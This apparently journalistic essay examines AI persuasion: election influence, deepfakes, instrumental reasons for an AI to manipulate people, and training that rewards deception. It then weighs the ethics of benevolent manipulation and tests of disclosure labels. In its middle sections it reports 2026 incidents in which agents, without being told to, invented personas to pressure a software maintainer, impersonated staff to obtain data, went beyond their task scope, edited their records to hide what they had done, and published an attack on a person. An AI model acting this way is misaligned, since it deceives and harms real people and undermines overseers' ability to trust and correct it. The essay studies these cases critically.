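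Supporters of the swarm argument also say that a message that does little once might have more effect after a hundred encounters. Kalla's result is evidence against this for a single chatbot that discusses a subject only when its user brings it up. Repetition by what look like many different people could work differently. In the 2023 field experiment on X, about seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, over three times the effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot. The two studies measured different attitudes, and real activists wrote many of the posts on X. Still, the experiment shows that a feed can change the political attitudes of people who never agreed to a debate.

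### Campaigns nobody noticed

Researchers know only about the influence operations that someone caught. Clumsy ones are easier to catch, so the public record probably makes such operations look less effective than they are. Chong told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might have gone unnoticed or been stopped quietly, and that people who were targeted have a reason not to talk about it. Campaigns in private messaging apps are especially hard to trace.

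This is a good reason not to treat the quiet midterms as proof that AI influence doesn't work, but it isn't evidence that a successful hidden campaign took place. A larger campaign would have been harder to hide because more people would have seen its messages.

Safeguards may also have limited AI influence on the election. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up special election teams after the US government cut back its own in 2025, although Meta and other social media companies had also reduced their platform safety teams. Ahmed thought it was too early to say whether the safeguards had worked, partly because researchers depend on the companies for data. If the safeguards did work, AI could have more influence on the next election without them.

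### Doubt about real evidence

Ahmed is more worried that fakes will lead people to doubt real evidence than that they will change votes. Someone caught on video can claim that AI made the video, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes become more common.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the dam is leaking, and then sees a video of water coming through the wall. If the dam were leaking, somebody would certainly have filmed it. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody would have faked such a video if it weren't. She should then be about 93 per cent sure that there is a leak. If she puts the chance of a fake at 40 per cent instead, she should be only 38 per cent sure, even though the video is real and she has reasoned correctly both times.

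Absurd advertisements that nobody believes could still make voters distrust the next video they see, and so could news reports about how common fakes have become. Ahmed bases his concern on his research in several countries on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of people. An election result can't show whether the midterms made such distrust worse. To find out, researchers would have to show people genuine and fake videos over several years and record how often they rejected the genuine ones.

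## Could an AI manipulate people for ends of its own?

In the midterm campaigns, people chose the goals and used AI to pursue them. An older worry is that an AI could pursue a goal nobody gave it by influencing people.

Most large goals are easier to reach with people's help, or at least without their interference. Persuasion is one way to get that help. So a capable AI whose goal conflicts with what people want has a reason to persuade them, and a reason to manipulate them if they would refuse an honest request.

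The town's model that favours whatever keeps it in charge of the waterworks can't sign its own contract or vote on the council, but it could keep its position if the chief engineer reported no problems and the councillors thought a replacement would be risky. It could have a reason to influence the engineer without disliking the town or valuing power for its own sake. A model whose only goal was to keep the reservoir exactly 80 per cent full would have that reason, because it couldn't control the water level after someone replaced it.

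The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this kind of reasoning well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate, or instrumental, goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He also listed social manipulation among the skills that would make an AI powerful, since an AI cut off from the outside world could use it to persuade its keepers to let it out.

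But a system with a reason to manipulate people may still not do it. Its training may have given it a strong aversion to deception, or it may find breaking into a computer easier than winning someone over. Manipulation can also backfire. Suppose a system needs a person's approval for each task. Honest requests succeed 10 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 40 per cent, but the person shuts the system down whenever a deception fails.

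If the system has only one task, deception is four times as effective as honesty. If ten more tasks follow, it would complete 1.1 tasks on average by being honest throughout, but only 0.8 by deceiving the person on the first task and being honest afterwards. In this example, deceiving the person first completes more tasks only when fewer than five tasks follow the first.

A system with long-term goals would therefore have more reason to behave well while people could easily shut it down. This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because it could come from good values or from caution. This also suggests that crude manipulation should appear first in systems that have a single task and little to lose from being shut down.

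### Influence without a plot

Two early essays on AI persuasion describe dangers that don't require an AI with a secret goal. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo imagined people using increasingly effective persuasion software on one another until public reasoning became too poor for society to deal with the risks of more advanced AI. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes also treated persuasion as a danger partly separate from AI that seeks power. AI may become good at persuasion early, partly because feedback is quick and easy to get. A developer can find out within minutes whether a message changed someone's mind, but may wait years to learn whether policy advice was good.

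*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that does not depend on any persuader's intentions. It argues that beliefs, stories and customs have always needed people to create them and pass them on. This limits how harmful they can become, since a movement that ruins its followers' lives will tend to run out of followers. If AI systems write, select and respond to more and more of what circulates, ideas could spread without doing people any good. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and the state, with each change making the others harder to correct. For example, a government that no longer depended on people's work would have less reason to protect a culture that served them.

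Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen, and each step towards it may be convenient. A town might let AI write its newsletter, then its school plays, then most of the comments on both. The weak effect of stealth persuasion in ordinary life is some evidence against AI rapidly converting people, but it is weak evidence about a slow change in who produces a culture. The theory's main weakness is that it is hard to test. For centuries, people have complained that culture no longer serves them, and it isn't obvious what measurement would show that AI was responsible this time.

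### How training can reward influence

Training can reward an AI for influencing people even if its developers only want accurate predictions. Suppose a news app predicts whether a reader will click on a story about politics or one about sport. If she is equally likely to choose either, the app can't expect to be right more than half the time. But if weeks of political stories make her choose politics nine times out of ten, the app can be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting politics.

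Ordinary training may not reward the app for this, because it can score each prediction against the reader as she is at that moment. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the incentive can return when developers run several versions of a program side by side and copy the most successful ones, as they often do. As with the forecasting programs that cause bank runs, this selection favours versions that have made people more predictable.

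The researchers tested this with simple programs that could give up some reward now to receive more at the next step. Training for immediate reward should teach a program to ignore the later gain, but adding the selection stage often led programs to pursue it. Moving the programs between environments during training reduced the problem, because a program then no longer benefited from the changes it had made. These simulations show that the incentive can affect a program's behavior, but they don't measure how much real recommendation systems have changed their users.

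Training chatbots on users' approval can create a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to get good ratings from simulated users who wanted things such as emotional support or help with a booking. The model learned to manipulate and deceive them, for example by encouraging harmful habits or hiding that a booking had failed.

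Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. One would expect this from the ratings, since manipulating everyone would have annoyed the other 98 per cent. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour easy to miss. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Using another model to filter out manipulative conversations sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

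This experiment used a now very old model and simulated users, but a milder version of the problem soon affected real people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Later work extended the finding from individual users to audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The researchers had given the models the goal of winning, but had also told them to be truthful. Real voters might not have rewarded the disinformation, because unlike simulated voters they don't always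 read the message.

### What agents did in 2026

Most evidence about unprompted manipulation came from simulations like these until July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute asked AI agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. No one told the agents to deceive people or forbade them from doing so.

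In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It needed the approval of a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. The agent looked up the maintainers, invented several people online and used them to pressure one maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to seem harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

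The agent also wrote to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no real-world harm from this, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that AISI had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

The figures don't give a reliable rate for such behaviour. Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten runs, including nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five). But not all the actions involved deceiving people, and the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by a single agent.

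The difficulty of the task partly explains what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a person, although the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

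In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI, caused a similar incident by deliberately giving agents an impossible task. It wanted to see whether they would break rules when they couldn't succeed otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test called FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test.

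Epoch noticed and opened a line for the agents to message its staff. They sent 487 messages in three hours. In some they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the data. Nobody had told them to impersonate anyone. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that no private data was accessed.

There were no answers for the agents to obtain. Their impersonations also had little chance of fooling anyone, since Epoch had set up the line specifically for agents. So the incident provides evidence about what agents will try, but hardly any about how well it works. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), agents went on to impersonate people in further tests, including some that Epoch had agreed to, and Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November.

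Trajectory Labs identified the model behind the October agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch hadn't independently confirmed this. The agents had their built-in safeguards on, which makes their behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of unusual test settings. But an order never to give up comes close to asking for excessive persistence. Ordinary users also write such orders, usually without expecting the software to pretend to be somebody's colleague.

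### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

The February case happened outside any test. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It complained that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

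The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole.

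The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth having. It did win the agent some sympathy. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is one person's impression of people who chose to comment, some of whom may already have disliked the project's rule. Shambaugh published his own account of the dispute and thought it had protected his reputation, at least for now.

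Anthropic (2026) describes the agent's post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. That is plausible, but language models are trained on many angry posts by rejected programmers, and the agent could have imitated these without planning to coerce anyone. It published an apology within the same stretch of activity, so any attempt at coercion was not very persistent.

A person may have been behind the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent had acted without direction, 20 per cent that its operator had directed or approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human had only pretended to be an agent. Part of his evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. Software was therefore probably doing the work, but someone could still have sent it an instruction. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This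 AI Agent Cyberbullied* found the coverage too credulous. 404 Media pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had clearly come from humans.

### Whose ends were they?

In these incidents, people had asked the agents to solve a challenge, provide a set of answers and repair some software. If the accounts are right, the agents chose deception or public attack as a means, but there is no proof that any of them had a final goal of its own.

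The incidents therefore support only part of the argument from instrumental goals. They show that agents sometimes try, without anyone suggesting it, to influence a person who is in the way of their task, but not that any of these systems had a hidden goal, such as staying in operation. They also fit the prediction that crude manipulation would come first from systems with little to lose, since the agents in the two tests each had a single task to finish.

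It is only slightly reassuring that an agent was trying to complete an assignment, because a maintainer who faces its invented supporters is no better off. An ordinary goal may be enough to lead a system to manipulate people if it pursues that goal hard enough and its training hasn't taught it which methods are unacceptable.

### One person or a whole public

All three incidents centred on a few people who could give an agent what it was trying to get. A maintainer can approve a piece of code with one click, and the agent can see at once whether its attempt worked. Steering a public requires reaching many people and keeping their attention. The result takes time and may have other causes, so an agent might never find out whether a month of posts had changed an election.

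An AI looking for human help would therefore usually do better to start with gatekeepers. The waterworks model could more easily mislead the one engineer who signs the safety report than win over half the town. It would need the public only if the decision went to a vote, or if the engineer refused and it turned to residents to pressure her.

There is no documented case of an AI steering public opinion for a goal that nobody gave it. The February post comes closest, because strangers read it and some took the agent's side, but it concerned one maintainer and one rejected piece of code. Writing tools and ranking software can shift what the public reads, but there is no evidence that they do so to achieve anything through public opinion.

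The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no AI has manipulated the public for its own ends. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws mostly on what companies have published about their own models. It warns that companies may have failed to report, or even notice, much more severe incidents. An attempt to steer the public would also be harder to recognise than pressure on a maintainer, who can see the suspicious code. Anyone who found such a campaign would still have to show that no person had ordered it. Shambaugh couldn't establish that with certainty for a single blog post, even after the operator of the agent that wrote it had come forward.

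## When is it wrong for an AI to influence the public?

An AI could also influence people for a purpose that nearly everyone shares. Suppose a regional health service has a model run its vaccination campaign. Each winter, a disease kills one in 5,000 unvaccinated people but only one in 50,000 vaccinated people, so every 100,000 extra vaccinations save about 18 lives. In March, the region will vote on whether to pay for free vaccination clinics.

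The AI could simply publish these figures. It could tell the true story of a healthy 25-year-old woman who died of the disease, although most people who die of it are over 80. It could invent a patient and present her as real. Or it could time a true report of an outbreak so that people read it just before the vote. The AI is right about the vaccine, so any objection must be about its methods.

### Autonomy, deception, respect and harm

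One objection to manipulation is that it takes a decision away from the person who should make it. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The figures give residents something to deliberate about. The young woman's story is harder to classify. It may frighten a man of 30 into booking an appointment without thinking, or it may be the first thing that has made him think about the disease. Sunstein's definition allows for degrees, so the story can be slightly manipulative without being as bad as a lie.

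The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators leave their targets free to choose and usually depend on them to do so. But someone who chooses based on false information is less able to get what they want. A resident who wants to avoid serious risks will have a harder time doing so if an AI has misled him about which risks are serious.

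The invented patient is more obviously deceptive, but the true story may also deceive. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of someone who sells a worthless painkiller by truthfully mentioning dozens of satisfied customers. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, describe a similar problem with a story about someone who refuses a vaccine and develops polio. Every detail can be accurate, but the story shows the worst case, and readers tend to generalise from it. Printing the real risk beside the story may not be enough. Dahlstrom and Ho cite research in which vivid examples distorted people's sense of what was typical even when they were shown the correct figures.

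A fictional patient could therefore mislead people less than a real one. If the AI wrote about an imaginary 84-year-old man and labelled the story as fiction, readers would get a fairly accurate idea of who dies of the disease. Dahlstrom and Ho point out that fiction can portray an average experience that no single real case matches. The invented patient is deceptive because the AI claims she existed, while the true story misleads readers because the AI chose an unrepresentative patient.

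Another objection is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Massimo Renzo adds that the manipulator needs the target's reasoning to work, because that reasoning carries out the manipulator's plan. The timed report fits this description well, since voters would read it, think about it sensibly and vote for the clinics, as the AI had calculated.

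Klenk thinks manipulation can be mere indifference to whether people see reasons, so he would extend this objection even to the published figures. He discusses a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks good arguments will win. Suppose the AI tries all four methods on small groups, finds that the figures bring the most people to the clinics, and publishes them for that reason alone. On Klenk's definition, it has manipulated the residents, even though they read the same table an honest statistician would have given them.

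Klenk also tentatively suggests detecting manipulation by comparing the chosen method with the one someone would have picked to reveal reasons. The figures pass that test, because an honest adviser would have published them too. The definition and the test disagree here, and the test seems to better describe what has happened to the residents, since they have not been harmed. The AI's indifference matters more for what it does next. If frightening stories work better next winter, the AI will drop the figures, so nobody should trust it to keep informing people.

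Even a benevolent deception can do harm if it is exposed. Suppose the invented patient persuades 20,000 more people to get vaccinated than the honest campaign would, which saves 3.6 lives. Suppose also that if a journalist exposes the invention, 200,000 people lose trust in the health service and refuse the next vaccine. If the next disease is equally dangerous, 36 more people die. On average, the lie then does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. The AI would have to estimate that chance itself, and if its estimate were too low, it could keep inventing patients even when this did more harm than good.

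### Who chooses the date?

The obvious defence of the timed report is that the health service has to publish it on some date, and any date will affect somebody's opinion. People defend other small influences on choice in the same way. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate first.

The encyclopedia answers this with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He sees a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for choosing whom to bump and when.

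The same report could come out on the same date whether or not the health service was being fair, so it would help to know how it usually chooses its dates. If it publishes every outbreak report as soon as staff have checked it, one may happen to come out just before a vote, and the losing side has no grounds for complaint. If it held this report back for three weeks, or would have held a reassuring one until after the vote, then it has used the public's information to help one side.

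Delay can also do direct harm. People who could have avoided infection during those three weeks might catch the disease because the AI was waiting for a better moment to warn them.

### Can a good purpose justify manipulation?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who could find a bomb by manipulating the terrorist who hid it. Most people would want him to do it. One explanation is that manipulation always counts against an action but saving lives can count for more. On this view, he should still use an honest method if one would work as well. Another is that there is nothing wrong with manipulating the terrorist in the first place. Marcia Baron combines the two explanations. She holds that manipulation is normally wrong, but that it is sometimes harmless, as when a footballer fakes a pass, and that its wrongness is sometimes outweighed.

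Sunstein accepts that a manipulative act can be good, and gives the example of a doctor who manipulates a patient to protect her health. This is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own benefit. He also describes how his mother told his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when he had a brain tumour and about a year to live. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. But she had known her husband for decades and could judge what he would have wanted, while the health service's AI would be making that judgement with little information about the people involved.

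*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) argues that outsiders who replace someone's choice with their own usually lack information that the person has, which is the main practical argument against paternalism. An AI could know far more than residents do about the disease, but it would still know less about how much each of them fears needles, values a day's wages or distrusts the health service, and these also affect whether vaccination is the right choice for them. Renzo thinks paternalistic manipulation is disrespectful even when the manipulator gets all this right, because the manipulator makes your happiness his goal but doesn't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

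Vaccination may protect other people as well as the person vaccinated. That strengthens the case for overriding individual choices, but not necessarily for doing so secretly. The region could pass a law requiring vaccination for certain jobs. Sunstein points out that coercion is usually open and involves no trickery. Residents would know about the law and could challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who passed it, but they could do none of this about a patient they didn't know was invented.

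Plato gave the best-known defence of lying to a whole public. In the *Republic*, Socrates suggests teaching citizens that they all grew inside the earth and are therefore siblings, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into farmers and craftsmen. This "noble lie" is meant to make people loyal to one another and content with their place. Socrates doubts that the first generation would believe it but hopes that later ones will. He also wants rulers to steer events by rigging the lotteries that pair couples for breeding, so that people who lose out blame luck, which works only if the public doesn't learn how the draw is run.

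In the *Republic*, Socrates compares lies to a medicine that only doctors should handle. But the lie he proposes also justifies the rulers' power. If the rulers are wrong about who is fit to govern, the people with the most reason to say so have learned from childhood that they are made of bronze and so unfit to rule. The rulers are supposed to promote a craftsman's child who has gold in him, but they also decide which children have it.

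In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called Machines manage the world's economy and may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. Small things start to go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel company producing too much. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing these problems on purpose to reduce their opponents' influence while harming them as little as possible. She thinks the Machines don't explain themselves because people would be hurt to learn that they no longer control their future. The politician she tells finds this horrible, but she suggests that it may be wonderful, because humanity will never again have to suffer wars or economic collapse.

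Calvin's view depends on the Machines being right, which the story lets readers assume. But a real system that was badly wrong about what people need would also conclude that humanity depended on it and that its critics were dangerous. By removing those critics from positions of influence, it would remove the people most likely to notice its mistakes. The health service's AI would create the same risk if it began timing events to discredit doctors who questioned its figures.

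### Would it survive disclosure?

Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only if its principle stays secret. John Rawls also thought that the principles governing a society should be public. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied this idea to *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. According to Hansen and Jespersen's *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Thaler and Sunstein consider nudging acceptable if it respects people's freedom to choose and follows Rawls's publicity principle. That principle is roughly that a government shouldn't use a method it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

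"Surviving disclosure" could mean that the influence still works once people know about it, or that people still accept it. An influence can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Unannounced fire drills don't work if everyone knows the dates, but most employees accept that their employer holds them. Stories in the experiment by Musolff and colleagues swayed people who knew the stories were irrelevant. An influence can therefore work after disclosure without being fair, so the moral test should be whether people would accept the method.

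The published figures pass easily. The young woman's story could pass if the campaign added, "We chose her because her death is shocking. Most people who die of this disease are over 80." Some readers would be less moved, but any support the campaign lost would be support that depended on their not knowing this. A timed report passes if the health service follows a publication rule it announced in advance. It probably fails if the service has to admit it held the report back to influence the vote.

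The invented patient fails this test because the health service could hardly announce that its AI sometimes presents made-up patients as real. Residents would then doubt the real patients too. An exception for worthy causes doesn't help much. A police force can announce that it will deceive kidnappers, since the public wants that and isn't the target, but a health service that lies to the public needs the same people to believe it and to approve of the lying.

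Plato's rulers and Asimov's Machines fail for the same reason. Calvin says the Machines stay silent because the truth would make people unhappy, which is close to admitting that people would object.

### Which stories may a campaign tell?

The publicity test would be too strict if it ruled out every persuasive story. Dahlstrom and Ho suggest asking what a story is for. A story meant to win agreement might hide the other side's values and follow a character who comes to accept the campaign's view. If the aim is to help people understand, the story would use a neutral character, or several who disagree, and show what each of them cares about. Dahlstrom and Ho cite research showing that stories become much less persuasive once people realise that someone is trying to persuade them. Stories that aim at understanding keep their benefit when people know their purpose, so the communicator doesn't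 need to hide it.

For the vaccination campaign, the AI could write about two sisters. One gets vaccinated, while the other worries about side effects and losing a day's pay. Readers would learn how the vaccine works and why a reasonable person might hesitate. The story would probably persuade fewer people than the one about the young woman's death, though the health service might learn something useful from it about why people weren't coming.

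Dahlstrom and Ho think the benefits of vaccination may sometimes justify persuading people at some loss to their autonomy, especially when nearly everyone wants the same outcome. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke between "tornado politics", in which everybody wants to escape and only needs to know how, and "abortion politics", in which people disagree about values and science can't settle the matter. Advice during an outbreak is close to the tornado case. The vote on the clinics is further from it, because people who agree about the vaccine may still disagree about whether the money should go to clinics or schools. The young woman's story might therefore be acceptable on a clinic poster but not in a campaign leaflet about the vote.

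Whether influence is wrong also depends on what people expect of the speaker. Dahlstrom and Ho note that the public expects scientists and journalists to be objective, but expects a press officer to promote an employer. An AI that openly campaigns for the health service is like the press officer, while a general assistant that people use for homework and recipes is more like the journalist. The assistant would exploit people's trust if it slipped the same story into an answer about sore throats.

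Refusing to tell stories can also do harm. Opponents of vaccination tell a powerful story about a child who developed autism just after an injection, although studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism. Dahlstrom and Ho warn that avoiding stories completely may amount to giving in to those who use them. A campaign that published only tables could leave residents with no story to remember except the false one.

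### One speaker, millions of listeners

A doctor who tells a patient a slightly misleading story does a small wrong to one person. An AI that tells the same story to a million people repeats that wrong a million times, and the scale also creates problems beyond the sum of those small wrongs.

If 1,000 doctors each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a vaccine, and they judge independently, about 50 of them will give bad advice and the other 950 can correct them. If one model with the same chance of error advises everyone, the average number of people misled is the same, but when the model is wrong, everyone gets bad advice and there may be nobody left to notice the mistake.

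People generally think an elected government has a right to govern even those who voted against it, partly because voters made up their own minds. Suppose 49 per cent of voters support the clinics and the timed report raises this to 51 per cent. Hardly any individual voter has much to complain about, but the losing side does, because a public service that they also pay for has used its control of information to decide the result. This objection would hold even if the clinics were a good idea.

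Consent is the natural way to make influence acceptable, but it can be too easy to obtain. Sunstein recounts that people who took a personality quiz on Facebook were "taken to have 'agreed'" to let Cambridge Analytica track them, and that the firm obtained data on about 87 million users. An AI that addresses the public for years could do something worse by producing sincere agreement itself. If the health service's AI spends ten years telling residents how well it looks after them, a large majority may approve of its methods when asked.

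This weakens the publicity test, since people may accept a method because of what it has done to them. It also weakens a sign of manipulation Sunstein relies on, which is that people justifiably feel betrayed afterwards. Plato's later generations wouldn't feel betrayed, because they would believe the lie. A better check would be to ask people before the campaign begins, or a group that hasn't been exposed to it, and to let critics put their case first. People should also be able to withdraw their consent later. None of this works once everyone has used the same system since childhood.

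Finally, influence over the public gives power to whoever controls the model. The health service may have good motives, but its next director could use the same system and the same residents' trust to defend a failing hospital. On X, a single line in Grok's instructions was enough to bias its explanations of posts about abortion. Residents who accept hidden influence because it promotes vaccination could not tell when its purpose had changed.

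Philosophers sometimes excuse manipulation by people who have no other way to get what they need, such as prisoners or women in societies that don't let them act openly. Whoever controls a model that reaches millions of people can't use that excuse, because they can publish their arguments and be sure people will hear them.

### Isn't politics like this already?

Human campaigners choose unrepresentative victims, play frightening music over pictures of their opponents and release reports when it suits them. Some philosophers also think much manipulation is harmless. Buss points out that it is a normal part of romance, and Shlomo Cohen notes that people use it to put one another at ease. It would be odd to hold a vaccination campaign to a standard that no party meets, particularly if its opponents felt free to ignore that standard.

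This is a good argument against banning AI from telling selective stories. It is weaker as a defense of hidden influence by a system that people trust to be neutral. People can't discount a story the way they would discount a party leaflet if they don't know who chose it, and they won't get an opposing story if everyone relies on the same assistant.

The more hopeful reply is that AI may leave people better informed than they would otherwise be. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and in the election experiments most of their claims were accurate. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) proposes AI "choice engines" that correct consumers' poor information and biases while leaving them free to choose. In the vaccination campaign, a model might ask residents about their age and health and tell each of them their own risk. That would be more useful than the published figures,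 and much more useful than the young woman's story.

However, an AI can treat people unfairly even when it leaves them better informed. Suppose a resident thinks the disease kills one unvaccinated person in a million, and after the story he thinks it kills one in 100. The true figure is one in 5,000, so he was wrong by a factor of 200 and is now wrong by a factor of 50. His belief is now more accurate, and his decision to get vaccinated may be better. He could still reasonably complain that the AI replaced one mistake with another that suited its aims, when it could have told him the true figure.

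A fair comparison would therefore look at what people learn as well as how their opinions change. If residents learned more about the disease, including facts that count against the clinics, the AI could reasonably be said to have helped them decide. If they learned only the facts on one side, it would have helped the health service rather than the residents.

### Experiments on people who haven't agreed

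Researchers who study persuasion face the same question. The Zurich team defended its invented commenters on Reddit by arguing that people would have behaved differently if they had known the commenters weren't real. That is probably true, but the health service could make the same argument about its invented patient.

Research ethics doesn't require full disclosure in every case. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell participants the truth afterwards. The Zurich team could argue that asking for consent was impracticable, but it is hard to call the risk minimal when a machine may pose as a trauma survivor to someone who has been through the same trauma.

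Members of ChangeMyView had arguably agreed to be persuaded, since they had invited strangers to change their minds. But they had agreed to hear from other people, not from an AI, and their agreement didn't cover the made-up experiences that many of the comments relied on. Other readers hadn't invited anyone to persuade them.

Facebook had caused a similar outcry earlier. In 2012 it altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether showing them fewer positive or negative posts would change the emotions they expressed. It did, as Sunstein recounts, and people were alarmed because a platform that could do this as an experiment could also do it for its own purposes. The Zurich team's deception went further, because it used invented stories while Facebook's users read real posts. Its study also couldn't show whether those stories were what persuaded people, and deception is harder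 to justify when a study can't answer its question.

The Zurich team could have gathered similar evidence with less deception. The researchers who rearranged feeds on X asked users for their agreement first, and those who ran the conspiracy experiments corrected everyone whom the AI had misled. The Zurich team could have asked forum members to volunteer to receive some AI-written replies at an unknown time over the following year. Fewer people would have taken part, and they would have been a little more suspicious than usual, but they would have had the chance to refuse.

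## What protects people, and what do the rules forbid?

The simplest protection is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which the Zurich team never did. Several governments require this disclosure, but in experiments it has hardly reduced persuasion.

Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug imports and salaries for college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. Over 90 per cent of people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the labels made no meaningful difference.

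*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which the large *Science* study had found fairly strong effects. They reused that study's most effective instructions, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal.

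One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the command to hide its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

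Everyone talked to the chatbot, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the shifts themselves. Showing people the instructions cut the shift by about half. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

### Why purpose matters more than authorship

People already knew what the label told them. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

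Knowing that a machine wrote an argument also doesn't help people judge it, but knowing the argument's purpose can. If a neutral adviser gives a resident ten points in favour of a new dam and none against, she can reasonably conclude that there isn't much to say against it. If the adviser was told to argue for the dam, she can't infer anything from the missing objections. Learning that a machine wrote the list doesn't help her work out whether it was meant to be neutral.

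The participants' answers fit this explanation. People who had seen the instructions thought up more objections and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, but they weren't significantly angrier.

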